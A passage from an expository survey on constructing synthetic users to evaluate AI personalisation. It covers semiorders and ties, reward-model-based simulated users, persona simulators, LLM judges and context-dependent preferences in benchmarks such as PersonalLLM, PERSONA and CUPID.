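Neither rule lets the user call two dishes equally good. Utilities that vary continuously are almost never exactly equal, and a Bradley–Terry user who is nearly indifferent between two dishes still picks one. To get ties, a researcher has to count two dishes as tied when their utilities differ by less than a set threshold.

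Suppose three options have utilities of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4, and the threshold is 0.3. The first option ties with the second and the second ties with the third, but the user strictly prefers the third to the first, because that gap is 0.4. Indifference is no longer transitive, so the options don't divide into indifference sets.

R. Duncan Luce named this pattern a *semiorder* in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* (1956). He imagined someone who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five, and a row of 401 cups that goes from one cube to five in steps of a hundredth of a cube. She can't taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so she is indifferent between them, yet she strictly prefers the first cup to the last. A semiorder is arguably a more realistic model of a person than a preference ordering with ties. Real ratings can produce one too. The five-point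 tie threshold that Kirk and colleagues used for PRISM would tie a score of 64 with both 60 and 68, but would not tie 60 with 68.

A semiorder is awkward as an answer key, though, because a system that outputs a preference ordering can't match it exactly. In the example with three options, even the closest orderings break one of the two ties, which adds 0.5 to the Kendall distance at p = 0.5. A tester can still calculate strict preference overlap (SPO) as before, because strict preferences in a semiorder are transitive.

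*Binning* restores the indifference sets by dividing the utility scale into intervals and treating options in the same interval as tied. With cuts at 0.9, 1.2 and 1.5, the option at 1.0 is alone and the options at 1.2 and 1.4 tie. The drawback is that options at 1.19 and 1.21 fall into different bins, while options at 1.21 and 1.49 tie. The ties also change if the cuts move. With cuts at 1.0, 1.3 and 1.6, the option at 1.2 ties with the one at 1.0 instead. I would use bins when the test needs indifference sets, and rerun the scoring with shifted cuts to check whether the results depend on where the cuts fall.

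The size of the threshold also needs a justification, because the units of utility are arbitrary. One justification comes from the Bradley–Terry rule, under which a gap of 0.3 corresponds to choosing the better option 57% of the time. A threshold of 0.3 therefore treats two options as tied if the choice between them would be closer than 57 to 43.

One utility function can support many choice rules. In *B-Pref*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) built simulated teachers for training simulated robots. Each teacher compares two short clips of a robot's movement and has access to the true reward at every moment of both.

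| Teacher | How the teacher answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Picks the clip with the higher total reward |
| Stoc | Picks at random with Bradley–Terry odds |
| Mistake | Picks as Oracle does, but sometimes gives the opposite answer |
| Skip | Gives no answer when neither clip earns enough reward |
| Equal | Reports "equal" when the totals are close |
| Myopic | Puts more weight on the end of each clip |

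The Equal teacher uses a threshold, so its ties form a semiorder. The learning algorithm records "equal" as half a win for each clip. When the Skip teacher withholds an answer, the algorithm discards the pair. This distinguishes a tie from a missing comparison, which a test with only two possible answers cannot do.

### Recovering a known user

These users are useful mainly because a tester knows their true weights. She can give a system some of a user's answers, let it estimate the weights, and measure the error directly. With a human user, she could only check the estimate against more of that person's answers, which also contain errors.

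For the food users, the natural measure of error is the angle between the true arrow and the estimated one. If the differences between dishes point in all directions equally often, the share of pairs that the system ranks backwards is this angle divided by 180 degrees. An estimate 18 degrees off therefore ranks 10% of the pairs backwards.

Known weights also make it possible to calculate how many comparisons a system needs. Twenty suggestions form 190 pairs. As the arrow turns through a full circle, each pair swaps places twice, so the users can have at most 380 different rankings, out of about 2.4 billion billion for 20 items. Each answer can at best halve the number of rankings that remain possible, so identifying the right one among 380 takes at least nine error-free answers in the worst case. Finding only the favourite can take fewer.

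Pădurean and colleagues propose UserAlign, a method that keeps only the arrows that fit all the answers so far. At each step, it pairs the suggestion that looks best on the current estimate with the one that could beat it by the most according to any remaining arrow. It stops when no remaining arrow gives the second suggestion more than a small lead. UserAlign treats every answer as error-free, so a single answer can rule out half the arrows. A more cautious version allows for Bradley–Terry errors and provably finds a nearly best suggestion with high probability.

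On the food users, UserAlign found good suggestions in fewer comparisons than the cautious version, even when the users' answers contained random errors. In another food test, GPT-4o-mini played the users from short descriptions. UserAlign averaged 19 comparisons, and its final suggestion beat GPT-4o's default answer 99% of the time. The cautious version used all 199 allowed comparisons and won 85% of the time, while 20 randomly chosen pairs gave a win rate of 90%. But GPT-4o-mini ran at a setting that minimises randomness, which by itself makes the assumption of error-free answers nearly true. These users also have no true weights, so the win rate can show whether the system found a suggestion they like but not whether it correctly inferred their reasons.

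*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) sets a harder recovery problem. Each user has a weight of +1 (like) or −1 (dislike) on each of 13 measured features of a response, including its length, its shares of adverbs and vowels, and how often it alliterates. This allows 8,192 different users. The system doesn't see these features. It learns 32 of its own from comparisons by a group of training users, then estimates weights on those for 500 new users. The table gives its accuracy at predicting the new users' choices between two responses.

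| Comparisons from the new user | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 5 | 59% |
| 10 | 71% |
| 30 | 77% |
| 90 | 79% |

Most of the benefit arrives within 30 comparisons. Ten could not identify every user even in principle, because telling 8,192 users apart takes at least 13 error-free answers in the worst case. Barreto and colleagues use the rule without random error, so noise in the new user's answers can't explain the remaining mistakes. (Their rule also has no ties. If two responses had exactly equal utility, it would record a win for the second.)

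These users are unlike real people, and their odd preferences make them useful for testing. Common sense was enough to match most of the in-car user's strict preferences, but it doesn't help with a user who likes vowels and dislikes adverbs, so a model has to use the examples it is given. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-4o did no better than chance on these users after seeing ten examples. Newer models may well do better.

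### Users made from reward models

Features such as spiciness and vowel counts capture little of what people want from a chatbot. *PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2024) replaces them with scores from *reward models*, which are trained to score AI responses in a way that predicts human approval. The construction has four steps.

1. Collect open-ended prompts. The researchers sampled 10,402 from existing datasets and set 1,000 of them aside for testing.
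2. Have eight strong language models answer each prompt. Earlier datasets often pair a good answer with a bad one, which leaves little room for taste. Eight good answers leave more.
3. Score every answer with ten publicly available reward models, which gives about 830,000 scores.
4. Give each user a weight for each reward model, with no weight below zero and a total of 1.

The utility of response y to prompt x for user i is then

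Rⁱ(x, y) = w₁ⁱ · RM₁(x, y) + … + w₁₀ⁱ · RM₁₀(x, y)

Suppose there are only two reward models, which score a short answer 2 and 0 and a long answer 1 and 3. A user with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 gives the short answer a utility of 1.8 and the long one 1.2, so she prefers the short one. A user with weights of 0.5 and 0.5 gives them utilities of 1 and 2, so she prefers the long one.

For the user with equal weights, the second model has more influence than the first because it separates the answers by three points rather than one. The short answer wins only if the first model has more than 75% of the weight. Reward models can have quite different scales, and the formula adds their scores without adjusting for this, so a weight of 0.5 doesn't mean that a model determines half of the user's taste. Dividing each model's scores by their standard deviation before adding them would make the weights easier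 to interpret.

Adding a simulated user takes almost no work, because the scores already exist and each user needs only ten weights. Zollo and colleagues simulated histories for 10,000 users, each with 50 rated prompts, to test whether a chatbot could serve a new user better by drawing on examples from similar users. The examples helped, but only slightly. They could also score replies that the chatbot wrote during the test, since the ten reward models can score any text.

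### Controlling how different the users are

The weights come from a *Dirichlet distribution*, which generates sets of non-negative numbers that add up to 1. Its parameter α controls how evenly the weight spreads. When α is large, every user gets weights near 0.1, so the users are nearly alike. When α is very small, nearly all of a user's weight falls on one reward model.

The sum of a user's squared weights summarizes how concentrated the weights are. With ten models, it equals 1 if one model has all the weight and 0.1 if all have equal weight, and its average is (α + 1) / (10α + 1).

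| α | Average sum of squared weights |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 0.92 |
| 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 0.1 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.11 |

Zollo and colleagues tried α values of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. At 0.01, users clustered tightly around the ten reward models, and preferences became more uniform as α rose. The researchers chose 0.05 for their experiments. Even at that value, a typical user's preferences come mostly from one reward model, with some influence from one or two others.

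### The check against human opinion

Zollo and colleagues compared their simulated users with people by asking the simulated users survey questions from OpinionQA, a dataset with answers from a large sample of Americans. One question asks whether men and women are basically similar or different in their hobbies and interests. The researchers scored the match between the simulated and human distributions of answers as 1 minus the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much of one distribution would have to move, and how far, to match the other. The simulated users scored 0.839 for the US population as a whole. They also matched the human answers more closely than the language models in the comparison did for 59 of 60 demographic groups, the exception being people who did not finish high school.

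This is weaker evidence than it looks. The simulated users have no demographic traits, so the researchers compared the same simulated population with all 60 groups, and its scores ranged only from 0.80 to 0.84. OpenAI's small model ada scored between 0.78 and 0.84, while the far more capable text-davinci-003 never got above 0.72. Ada probably doesn't model American opinion better, so the metric may mostly reward answers that are spread out. A match between two populations also doesn't show that any simulated user resembles a particular person, because shuffling the answers to each question among the simulated users would not change the score.

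Zollo and colleagues don't claim that their users are realistic. They compare PersonalLLM to ImageNet, a dataset of labelled photographs used to test whether vision systems can tell 120 breeds of dog apart. Few people need a system that can do that, but methods that improved on ImageNet also improved on practical tasks. Whether the same is true of personalisation has to be tested, and the survey check doesn't settle it.

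### A hundred users in 2026

Researchers still use the design. Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) use PersonalLLM in *PAFO* to study whether personalised reward models work less well for people with unusual tastes. They simulate 100 users, each with 20 pairs of responses for training and 20 for testing. Each pair contains the user's highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses out of eight.

Each user's *support rate* is how often the other users agree with her choices. The 15 users with the lowest rates form the minority. A standard reward model that doesn't distinguish between users predicted 88% of the majority's choices and 57% of the minority's. PAFO, which trains a specialised model for each group and then combines them into one, reached 91% and 75%.

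Zhao and colleagues set α to 0.001 to make the preferences more uneven. At that value, almost every user is a copy of just one reward model, and each model has about ten copies on average. The hundred users therefore have only about ten distinct sets of preferences, and the minority probably consists of copies of the one or two reward models that differ most from the rest. This is enough to show that training on pooled data can neglect an unusual pattern of preferences, but it gives little evidence about how a method would treat fifteen people who are unusual in fifteen different ways.

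The small test set also matters, since the minority's results come from 300 pairs. PAFO's closest competitor, which simply gives the minority's data more weight in training, scored 73%, a difference of five pairs from PAFO.

Testing only the best response against the worst also makes the task easier. Eight responses form 28 pairs, and Zhao and colleagues use only the pair with the largest gap in utility. A system could do well on such pairs and still do badly on the closer choices a user faces when all the responses are decent.

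### One reward model, one user

Barreto and colleagues also ran a version in which each user is a single reward model rather than a mixture. They wanted a test in which nobody knows the features behind the preferences, as with people. They used the ten reward models from PersonalLLM and, for a second dataset, eight others. In each round they trained their system on the choices of all the reward models but one, then adapted it to the remaining one with 50 comparisons. In most cases, it matched or beat the versions that ignored differences between users.

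The reward models agreed with each other so much that Barreto and colleagues had to remove every example on which two or fewer of the ten differed from the majority. That left only splits of 7 to 3 or closer. The results therefore describe performance on contested examples, which are the interesting ones for personalisation but are not typical. The reward models agree because they learn from pooled judgements, and averages tend to resemble each other. Barreto and colleagues conjecture that their system's advantage would grow if individual people took the reward models' place, but they didn't test this.

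Each simulated user in PersonalLLM scores responses with a weighted mix of ten reward models, and no weight is negative. So if all ten models score one response above another, every user prefers that response, however many users are sampled. Barreto and colleagues' 13 features avoid this problem because a user can have a negative weight on any of them, but some of the resulting preferences are about things as trivial as vowels.

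A simulated user also can't want anything that the ten reward models don't score, and these models take only a prompt and a response as input. Suppose a real user asks for a birthday cake recipe and needs it to be nut-free because her daughter is allergic. Two excellent recipes, one with almonds and one without, might get nearly the same ten scores, and no choice of weights would make a simulated user avoid almonds only when her daughter is coming.

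## Describing preferences in words and letting a language model answer as the user

A sentence can express preferences that those weights could not, such as that a user avoids nuts when her daughter is coming. To build users this way, researchers start with a written persona and use a language model to infer what that person would want. A *simulator* is a language model instructed to answer or converse as a given user.

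The full process has five steps. Take an invented history teacher who lives alone and doesn't drive.

1. Write a profile. This covers her age, job, habits and perhaps a few events in her life.
2. Derive preferences from it. A language model reads the profile and proposes, for example, that she prefers small museums to famous ones because crowds tire her.
3. Filter out contradictions. A person or a second model removes a preference for driving holidays.
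4. Generate conversations that reveal the preferences. A model writes a chat in which she complains about two hours in a museum queue.
5. Score the system's responses. The system reads the chats, she asks what to do in Madrid, and a language model acting as the scorer (an *LLM judge*) compares the answer with her preference.

Step 2 produces the reference preferences, and step 4 produces the evidence. Language models perform most of every step, so one model's tendencies can affect the reference preferences, the evidence and the score.

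### From census records to preference pairs

In *PERSONA*, Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) built 1,586 personas that resemble the US population. They sampled from individual responses to a Census Bureau survey, because published census totals show little about how traits such as age and birthplace combine in one person. They used GPT-4 to check the resulting profiles for contradictions and removed about 8.5% of the profiles. They then added personality scores, quirks and mannerisms, and used GPT-4 to fill in open-ended details such as lifestyle. One persona is a 73-year-old retired manager from the Philippines who votes Democrat, gardens and talks with her hands. Another is a ten-year-old girl who is "too young to have political views" and likes to draw.

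The questions come from PRISM, the human dataset. Castricato and colleagues started with 8,011 prompts and dropped any that had no question mark, had fewer than five words or that GPT-4 classified as uncontroversial. They assigned the remaining 3,868 to personas at random. PRISM's participants chose their own topics, so a system trained on their data could learn to guess people's opinions from the subjects they raise. Random assignment prevents this, but it may also give a persona an unsuitable question, such as one about taxation for the ten-year-old.

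GPT-4 first answered each question without seeing the persona's profile. It then criticised that answer from the persona's point of view and rewrote it to suit the persona. Castricato and colleagues assumed that the persona always prefers the rewritten answer. The dataset has 200 pairs of original and rewritten answers per persona, or 317,200 pairs in total, half for training and half for testing.

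PERSONA thus goes straight from profile to labelled pairs, skipping step 2. None of the 33 profile fields describes what the person wants from a chatbot, so GPT-4 had to infer this each time. When GPT-4 played the personas and chose between the two answers, it picked the rewritten one 96% of the time. Castricato and colleagues warn that the fidelity of the feedback depends heavily on the model that plays the personas, and that models may play people from marginalised groups less well. The 96% figure doesn't resolve this concern, because GPT-4 also wrote both answers. If GPT-4 is wrong about what retired Filipino Democrats like, the same error will shape both the rewritten answer and its preference for that answer.

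A second problem is that the rewriting instructions favor short answers for every persona. For all 1,586 personas, Castricato and colleagues told GPT-4 that the persona prefers short answers and will hate a long one, and they required the rewrite to have fewer tokens (the word fragments that models process) than the original. If GPT-4 followed these instructions, the preferred answer is always the shorter one, and a system that always picks the shorter answer would get nearly every pair right without looking at the profile. Users of the dataset can test for this by checking how often the preferred answer is shorter.

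Every pair also compares a tailored answer with a generic one, so a system could learn to recognise tailored answers in general and still be unable to tell which persona an answer is for. Pairing the retired manager's rewrite with one written for another persona would test whether the system can tell the difference.

Castricato and colleagues also released a benchmark in which a system writes its own answer and an LLM judge decides whether the answer needs revision to suit the persona. Models without access to the profile passed only about 5% of the time, almost regardless of their size. Models did best when they first summarised the parts of the profile relevant to the question. A real user would probably accept more of the answers, because a judge looking for ways to personalise an answer will usually find one.

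### Written preferences and the chats that reveal them

*Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) follows all five steps. The researchers began with 150 one-sentence personas from a large public collection and discarded unsuitable ones, such as a description of a couple. GPT-4.1 expanded the rest into profiles, and the researchers kept 100. GPT-4.1 then wrote a life history and drafted 12 preferences for each user. After checks by people and a language model, the researchers kept ten per user. Each user also has three "generalised" preferences that follow from the first ten, for a total of 1,300 preferences across all users.

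Guo and colleagues set five requirements for the preferences:

- *Diverse*: they cover different topics and types.
- *Persona-related*: they fit the profile and sound like an individual.
- *Unique*: common sense is not enough to guess them. "Dislikes fast food" fails this requirement.
- *Value-free*: they are not always healthy or sensible. A user may enjoy fast food late at night.
- *Complete*: each comes with its reason, type and topic.

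Uniqueness matters most for testing personal fit because it excludes easy guesses, such as that a user wants an umbrella in the rain. The value-free requirement also helps. Without it, the users might all eat healthily, and an assistant that recommends salad to everyone would do well. The published examples don't always meet the standard. One user prefers herbal tea and fresh fruit to sugary sodas and packaged sweets because she values a balanced lifestyle, which seems about as easy to guess as a dislike of fast food.

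The chats reveal each of the ten original preferences in four ways, from explicit to implicit. One user finds gym workouts monotonous and would rather dance at community events. In the most explicit version, she tells the assistant this in a single message. In the second, she mentions it partway through a chat about weekend plans. In the third, she never states a preference but wonders how people drag themselves onto a treadmill every day. In the fourth, which covers several chats, she asks for advice on starting a gym routine and later reports that she joined a flash mob and had more fun than at any gym session. Guo and colleagues mix these chats with unrelated ones to create histories of up to 247,000 tokens. At the end, the user asks how she could stay active in her free time.

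To check that the chats contained enough evidence, Guo and colleagues showed people only the relevant chat, followed by a multiple-choice question. These participants chose the right option 98% of the time for the third version and 96% for the fourth. The options made this easier. Without any chat history, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite chose correctly 56% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. In the gym question, for example, the three wrong options are all structured workouts, so dancing stands out. With true-or-false questions, the same model scored 55%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

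Guo and colleagues recommend open-ended questions as the main test. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 graded the answers from 1 to 5 on whether they showed awareness of the preference, followed it and were useful. Of the seven models tested, OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini did best, but their scores fell as the preferences became more implicit. Scores for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and the larger of two Qwen3 models did not fall significantly, possibly because these models made little use of the preferences however the user expressed them.

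Longer histories lowered the scores of the GPT-5 models too. Moving the unrelated chats to the end of a history of the same length also lowered them, which put more text between the evidence and the question. A one-sentence reminder to consult the user's past preferences helped these models about as much as worked examples or a list of relevant past exchanges, at least with histories of 142,000 tokens. This suggests that they could often find the preference but didn't look for it unless reminded. Even with the reminder, they scored lower on generalised preferences than on the original ones without it.

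### Requirements hidden in a request

People want an assistant that can act for them to do more than write suitable answers. *From Profiling to Synthesis* (Song, Li and colleagues, August 2026) presents a benchmark for assistants that order food or make bookings. In one example, a user who has always liked spicy food has just had a wisdom tooth out. Asked to order dinner, current assistants typically choose something spicy, although they can recall the extraction if someone asks about it. The assistant must work out from the user's history that the food should be soft, because the request doesn't mention it.

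Song and colleagues give each of 400 personas a stable part and a changeable part (current state and role). GPT-5.1 generated the tasks. The histories show preferences through behaviour, so a user who likes concise reports might keep shortening long drafts without saying why. Only about one exchange in a hundred is relevant to a task. Of the 6,962 tasks, 4,682 require text, such as a plan or a piece of writing. The other 2,280 require an *API call*, a structured request to another program with a value for each parameter.

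The two kinds of output need different scoring. Free text requires a judgement of quality, while a tester can compare an API call with the expected values. Suppose the right dinner order has four slots: spice level none, texture soft, budget under £15 and delivery by seven. If an assistant gets only the spice level wrong, slot-by-slot scoring gives it 75% and all-or-nothing scoring gives it zero. The user with a wound in her mouth would think zero was the right score. If the only mistake were scheduling delivery for five past seven, 75% would seem fairer, or even a little harsh. Giving every slot equal credit treats these mistakes as equally bad.

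GPT-5.1 scored 69.2 on the benchmark and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 66.9. Song and colleagues' assistant, which searches the history for relevant behaviour and plans how to apply it before acting, raised DeepSeek-V3.2's score to 81.9. General tools for running agents didn't provide the same benefit. Claude Code, running on DeepSeek-V3.2, scored 80.5 on writing and design, compared with 68.1 for the plain model, but only 60.9 on daily consumption, compared with 79.8. The evaluation used DeepSeek-V3.2 and two Qwen3 models, and Song and colleagues' assistant ran on DeepSeek-V3.2 and one of those Qwen3 models, so the gain could partly reflect models scoring their own output too highly. This is one of several reasons to check LLM judges before relying on them.

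### The written preference or the simulator's answer

When a synthetic user is described in words, it is unclear whether the ground truth is the written preference or the answers the language model gives when simulating that user, and the two can disagree. Users defined by sorted piles or utility functions don't have this ambiguity.

Suppose a user's profile contains the lines "prefers brief answers" and "nervous in the kitchen", and the user asks how to cook rice. One reply gives the quantities and the time in 20 words. The other takes 150 words and explains what to do if the rice sticks. A language model answering as the user picks the longer reply. A tester then tries ten cooking questions, each with a brief and a long reply, and the model picks the long one seven times.

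| Assistant | Agreement with the written preference | Agreement with the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Always gives the brief reply | 100% | 30% |
| Always gives the long reply | 0% | 70% |

Which assistant scores better depends on which answer key the tester uses. The keys may disagree because the simulator sensibly inferred that a nervous cook wants more help, in which case the line about brief answers is too general. Or the model may favour detailed replies whichever user it plays, or its choices may vary from run to run.

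A few extra runs would help separate these explanations. The tester can repeat each question to see how much the choices vary. She can delete the line about the kitchen and check whether the simulator starts choosing brief replies. Finally, she can change "brief" to "detailed". If the simulator still picks the long reply seven times out of ten, the line about length isn't affecting its choices.

Existing datasets differ in what they treat as the user's true preference. Guo and colleagues use the written preference, which their judge receives along with the question and the response. In PERSONA, Castricato and colleagues label the rewritten answer as preferred, but they also use GPT-4 in the persona's role as an evaluator. If the 4% disagreement holds across the whole dataset, the label and the evaluator conflict on about 12,700 pairs. PERSONA's rewriting instructions are a third source of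 truth, since they include a preference for short answers that appears in no profile field.

Anyone can read and dispute a written preference, and it stays the same when a company updates its model. But it often doesn't determine which of two decent replies the user would like better. A language model simulating the user can choose between any two replies, though the simulated user's preferences may change if a newer model is used. Saving the simulator's choices preserves the old test, but those choices don't cover the new replies that a new system writes.

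For most tests of personal fit, the written preference is a better ground truth than the simulator's answers, provided that testers base the main score only on cases where the text clearly implies an answer. They can report the remaining cases separately, along with how often the simulator's answers contradict the text. If a study treats the simulator's answers as the ground truth, it should name the exact model and publish the instructions, since both then help define the simulated user.

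### Testing what a system has inferred

An explicit preference lets a tester find out whether a system understood the user or just predicted her choices. Suppose that in every pair of replies, a user picks the one that is both shorter and free of jargon. One system infers that she likes brevity, and another that she likes plain language. Both predict all her choices, so a dataset of only those choices can't show which system is right.

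If the researcher has written that a user "prefers plain language", she can ask each system to describe the user and compare the descriptions with the original. She can also add pairs in which one reply is long and plain and the other is short and technical, since she already knows that the user should choose the plain one. The same check works for users built from utility functions, because their weights are known.

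Tang, Akyürek and colleagues (2025), in *WikiPersonas*, ran such a test with 50 personas based on famous people, such as Bernie Sanders. They chose people who differ on at least one of 11 themes, including politics and diet. For each question, a small model called Zephyr wrote four varied replies without any information about the user. GPT-4 then judged which reply each persona would prefer, and human annotators agreed with 78% of its labels. Half of the questions are the same for every persona within a theme, and a liberal can prefer a reply that a conservative rejects. This makes it much harder for a model to succeed by always choosing the same kind of reply. Each persona has 100 pairs for training and 100 for testing.

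Tang and colleagues also gave GPT-4 each persona's name and had it write a reference description of the persona's background and preferences. They then asked models to infer a description without the name, from a few of the persona's questions and preferred replies. They scored each inferred description against the reference with ROUGE-1, which measures how many words two texts share.

| Model that inferred the description | Overlap with the right persona | Overlap with a random persona |
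|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4 | 0.29 | 0.26 |

Measured by shared words, Zephyr's descriptions fitted the right persona barely better than a random one, and GPT-4's did only slightly better. Shared words are a poor measure of meaning, since "she loves meat" and "she avoids meat" share most of their words. The inferred descriptions were still useful. Tang and colleagues trained a version of Zephyr on many personas and tested it on others. Its replies with GPT-4's inferred descriptions beat its replies without them in 68% of comparisons.

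GPT-4 wrote the reference descriptions and also chose the preferred replies, so a system that recovers the description of Bernie Sanders, for example, has recovered GPT-4's portrayal of him. Tang and colleagues don't claim that their personas faithfully represent the real people. An invented user is better for testing inference in this respect, because a researcher can write the preference first and derive the labels from it.

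### What a sentence leaves undecided

Even a carefully written preference gives little information about most pairs of options. Guo and colleagues sort the preferences they use into four types. The table applies each type to five activities (dancing, the gym, running, swimming and cycling), which form ten pairs.

| Type | Example | Pairs it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Relative | Prefers dancing to the gym | 1 |
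| Negative | Dislikes the gym, and anything else is acceptable | 4 |
| Exclusive | Accepts only dancing | 4 |
| Positive | Likes dancing, with no aversion to the rest | 0, or 4 if "likes" means "likes more than the rest" |

At least six pairs remain open in every case. Recording them as ties would repeat the problem with the bottom pile in the in-car study, because "anything else is acceptable" doesn't mean the user likes running and swimming equally. A researcher who wants ties in the answer key has to state them in the description, for example as "would be equally happy running or swimming".

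The four types roughly indicate how strong a preference is. Under Guo and colleagues' scoring guide, an answer that suggests only activities other than dancing gets 1 out of 5 if the user accepts only dancing and 3 if the user merely likes it. But within a type, strong and weak preferences count the same. A nut allergy and a dislike of raisins are both negative preferences, so a list of cakes that includes one with the unwanted ingredient would get a 2 in either case, even though nuts could put the allergic user in hospital.

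Trade-offs are even harder to put into a sentence. Guo and colleagues test one preference at a time, so a user who likes traditional inns and wants to stay near a station never has to choose between the two. In Song and colleagues' benchmark, 5,602 tasks involve three or more requirements, which makes conflicts more likely. The dental patient's need for soft food clearly overrides her taste for spice, but her history doesn't show how much extra she would pay for a suitable meal or how long she would wait for one. A utility function would specify both. A researcher who prefers to work in words could add a few choices to the profile, such as "would take the plain hotel by the station over an inn 40 minutes away", and use them as part of the answer key.

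A preference written as a sentence can at least include a condition, as with the mother who avoids nuts when her daughter is coming. Guo and colleagues leave conditional preferences to future work.

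## Preferences that hold in some situations and not in others

A researcher can build conditions like the mother's into a constructed user by specifying what the user wants in each situation. With a utility function, this means letting the weights depend on the context c:

u(y | c) = w₁(c) × f₁(y) + … + wₙ(c) × fₙ(y)

Here y is an option and f₁ to fₙ are its features. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who likes music with a strong rhythm and asks for audio to help her sleep. An assistant that remembers her taste may suggest fast tracks, which will keep her awake. The table adds two other requests she might make.

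| Request | Weight on strong rhythm | Her ordering |
|---|---|---|
| Music for a run | positive | fast playlist ≻ slow playlist |
| Audio for falling asleep | negative | slow playlist ≻ fast playlist |
| A podcast about tax returns | zero | lively theme tune ~ quiet theme tune |

A fixed profile would contain only "likes strong rhythms", which is a good guide to the first request but not to the other two. The 23 contexts in the in-car study similarly change the user's ordering, but the model in that study had no stored preference to misapply.

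The simplest way to test for sensitivity to context is to keep the options the same and change only the situation. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024) introduced more than 20,000 paired items that do this, generated by GPT-4 Turbo. Each item has a prompt, a context and two possible responses, and the other item in the pair has a different context that reverses the preference. A system that ignores the context will choose the same response both times and be right once, so it scores 50% however much it knows about people in general. However, the system is given the context, so it doesn't have to learn anything about a particular user.

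### Two collaborators, two kinds of advice

*CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a system can learn from past chats when a preference applies. In its example, a researcher asks an assistant for help with a paper. The researcher wants to focus on classical methods when the co-author is Dr. Chen, because the two have disagreed before, and on computational methods when it is Dr. Park, who argued for them. A profile that listed the same preference about methods for every paper would be wrong for one of the two papers.

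*Context factors* can be people, such as Dr. Chen and Dr. Park, or tools, places or events. Another invented user, a chemistry teacher, wants slides to rely on visual demonstrations for his regular class and on written explanations for his advanced class. Kim and colleagues build each user's history in five steps, mostly with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

1. Write a persona. There are 252, each with a career level, personality traits, personal values and a style of decision-making.
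2. Give the persona eight context factors, each with its own preference. The model writes a short backstory for each factor first, so that the preference is hard to guess from common sense. Two of the eight preferences contradict each other.
3. Plan 13 chats in chronological order. Four earlier chats involve the same factor as the final request, and the user's preference reverses after the first two of them. Two more involve the contrasting factor.
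4. Simulate the chats. GPT-4o plays the user, scores each reply from 1 to 10 and hints at what is wrong without stating the preference. The chat ends when a reply scores 10. A small Llama model plays the assistant, because a weaker assistant makes more mistakes for the user to comment on.
5. Remove some of the chats to make three test cases, each with eight past chats and the same final request.

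| Type of case | Chats with the same factor | Chats with the contrasting factor | Other chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Contrastive | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Changing | 2 before the change, 2 after | 0 | 4 |

The correct answer to the final request is the user's original preference in consistent and contrastive cases, and the opposite in changing cases. A system that reads only the request therefore can't get all three types right. The dataset has 756 cases, 252 of each type. The average history is about 8,200 tokens, so length alone shouldn't make the task hard.

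Kim and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic data may not fully represent how real users behave. They chose it because it let them control the difficulty, including how users reveal preferences and how often a context recurs. It also let them make sure that the chats contained enough evidence to infer each preference, and cover a wider variety of contexts, preferences and tasks. The changing cases illustrate the benefit of control, since it would be hard to find 252 real people who each reversed a preference after exactly two chats about it. Human annotators checked that the chats expressed the relevant preferences and that the final request didn't give the answer away. Kim and colleagues then revised about 9% of the cases.

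### Finding the right chat

In CUPID's inference task, the system infers the preference that applies to the new request. GPT-4o splits the true and inferred preferences into checklist items, about three per true preference, and compares them. *Precision* is the share of inferred items that match the true preference, and *recall* is the share of true items that the system inferred. Partial matches count as half. The F1 score combines precision and recall.

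The table shows F1 scores, as percentages, for four of the ten models. In the last column, the models saw only the past chats in which the relevant preference applied.

| Model | Consistent | Contrastive | Changing | Relevant chats only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58.6 | 54.1 | 54.5 | 76.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 51.9 | 48.5 | 47.4 | 70.8 |
| GPT-4o | 42.2 | 38.3 | 48.4 | 65.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 23.8 | 24.7 | 37.4 | 52.5 |

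Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best overall, with 49% precision and 65% recall. For comparison, if a contrastive history reveals six preferences of equal length, a system that lists all of them would have perfect recall and a precision of one sixth, which gives an F1 of 29%. Mistral 7B had a lower F1 than that.

Adding a contrasting factor lowered the scores of eight of the ten models, but only by two to five points. Removing the irrelevant chats raised scores by roughly 20 to 30 points, so the models' main difficulty was finding the right chats. Kim and colleagues examined 50 of DeepSeek-R1's worst answers and found that 86% described a preference from the wrong context. Half of the worst answers from Llama 3.1 405B relied on the request or on common sense instead of the history.

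Most models did better on changing cases than on consistent ones, which surprised Kim and colleagues. They found that models give more weight to recent chats, and the user's new preference tends to appear late in the history. A system that follows the user's most recent preference could therefore do well on these cases without detecting the change. In a harder case, the researcher would reverse a preference about Dr. Chen, then spend the last two chats on work with Dr. Park.

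The models could satisfy a preference when the prompt stated it. In writing a response to the final request, DeepSeek-R1 scored 9.7 out of 10 with the preference stated and 7.7 when it had to rely on the history. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 9.6 and 7.2. All ten models date from early 2025 or before, so these scores probably understate what current systems can do.

### Irrelevance as indifference

In every CUPID case, one of the user's preferences applies to the request. But a system also has to recognise when a stored preference is irrelevant to the request. Formally, an irrelevant preference has a weight of zero. The music lover ranks the two tax podcasts as equally good because their theme tunes don't matter to her, so an assistant that ranks the lively one higher gets her ranking wrong.

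Strict preference overlap does not detect this mistake because it excludes the user's ties. For example, one assistant might always apply her taste for strong rhythms, while another never applies it and rates the options as tied in every request. Their scores over the three requests in the table are as follows.

| Assistant | Strict preference overlap | Kendall distance (p = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Always applies the preference | 0.5 | 1.5 |
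| Never applies it | 0 | 1 |

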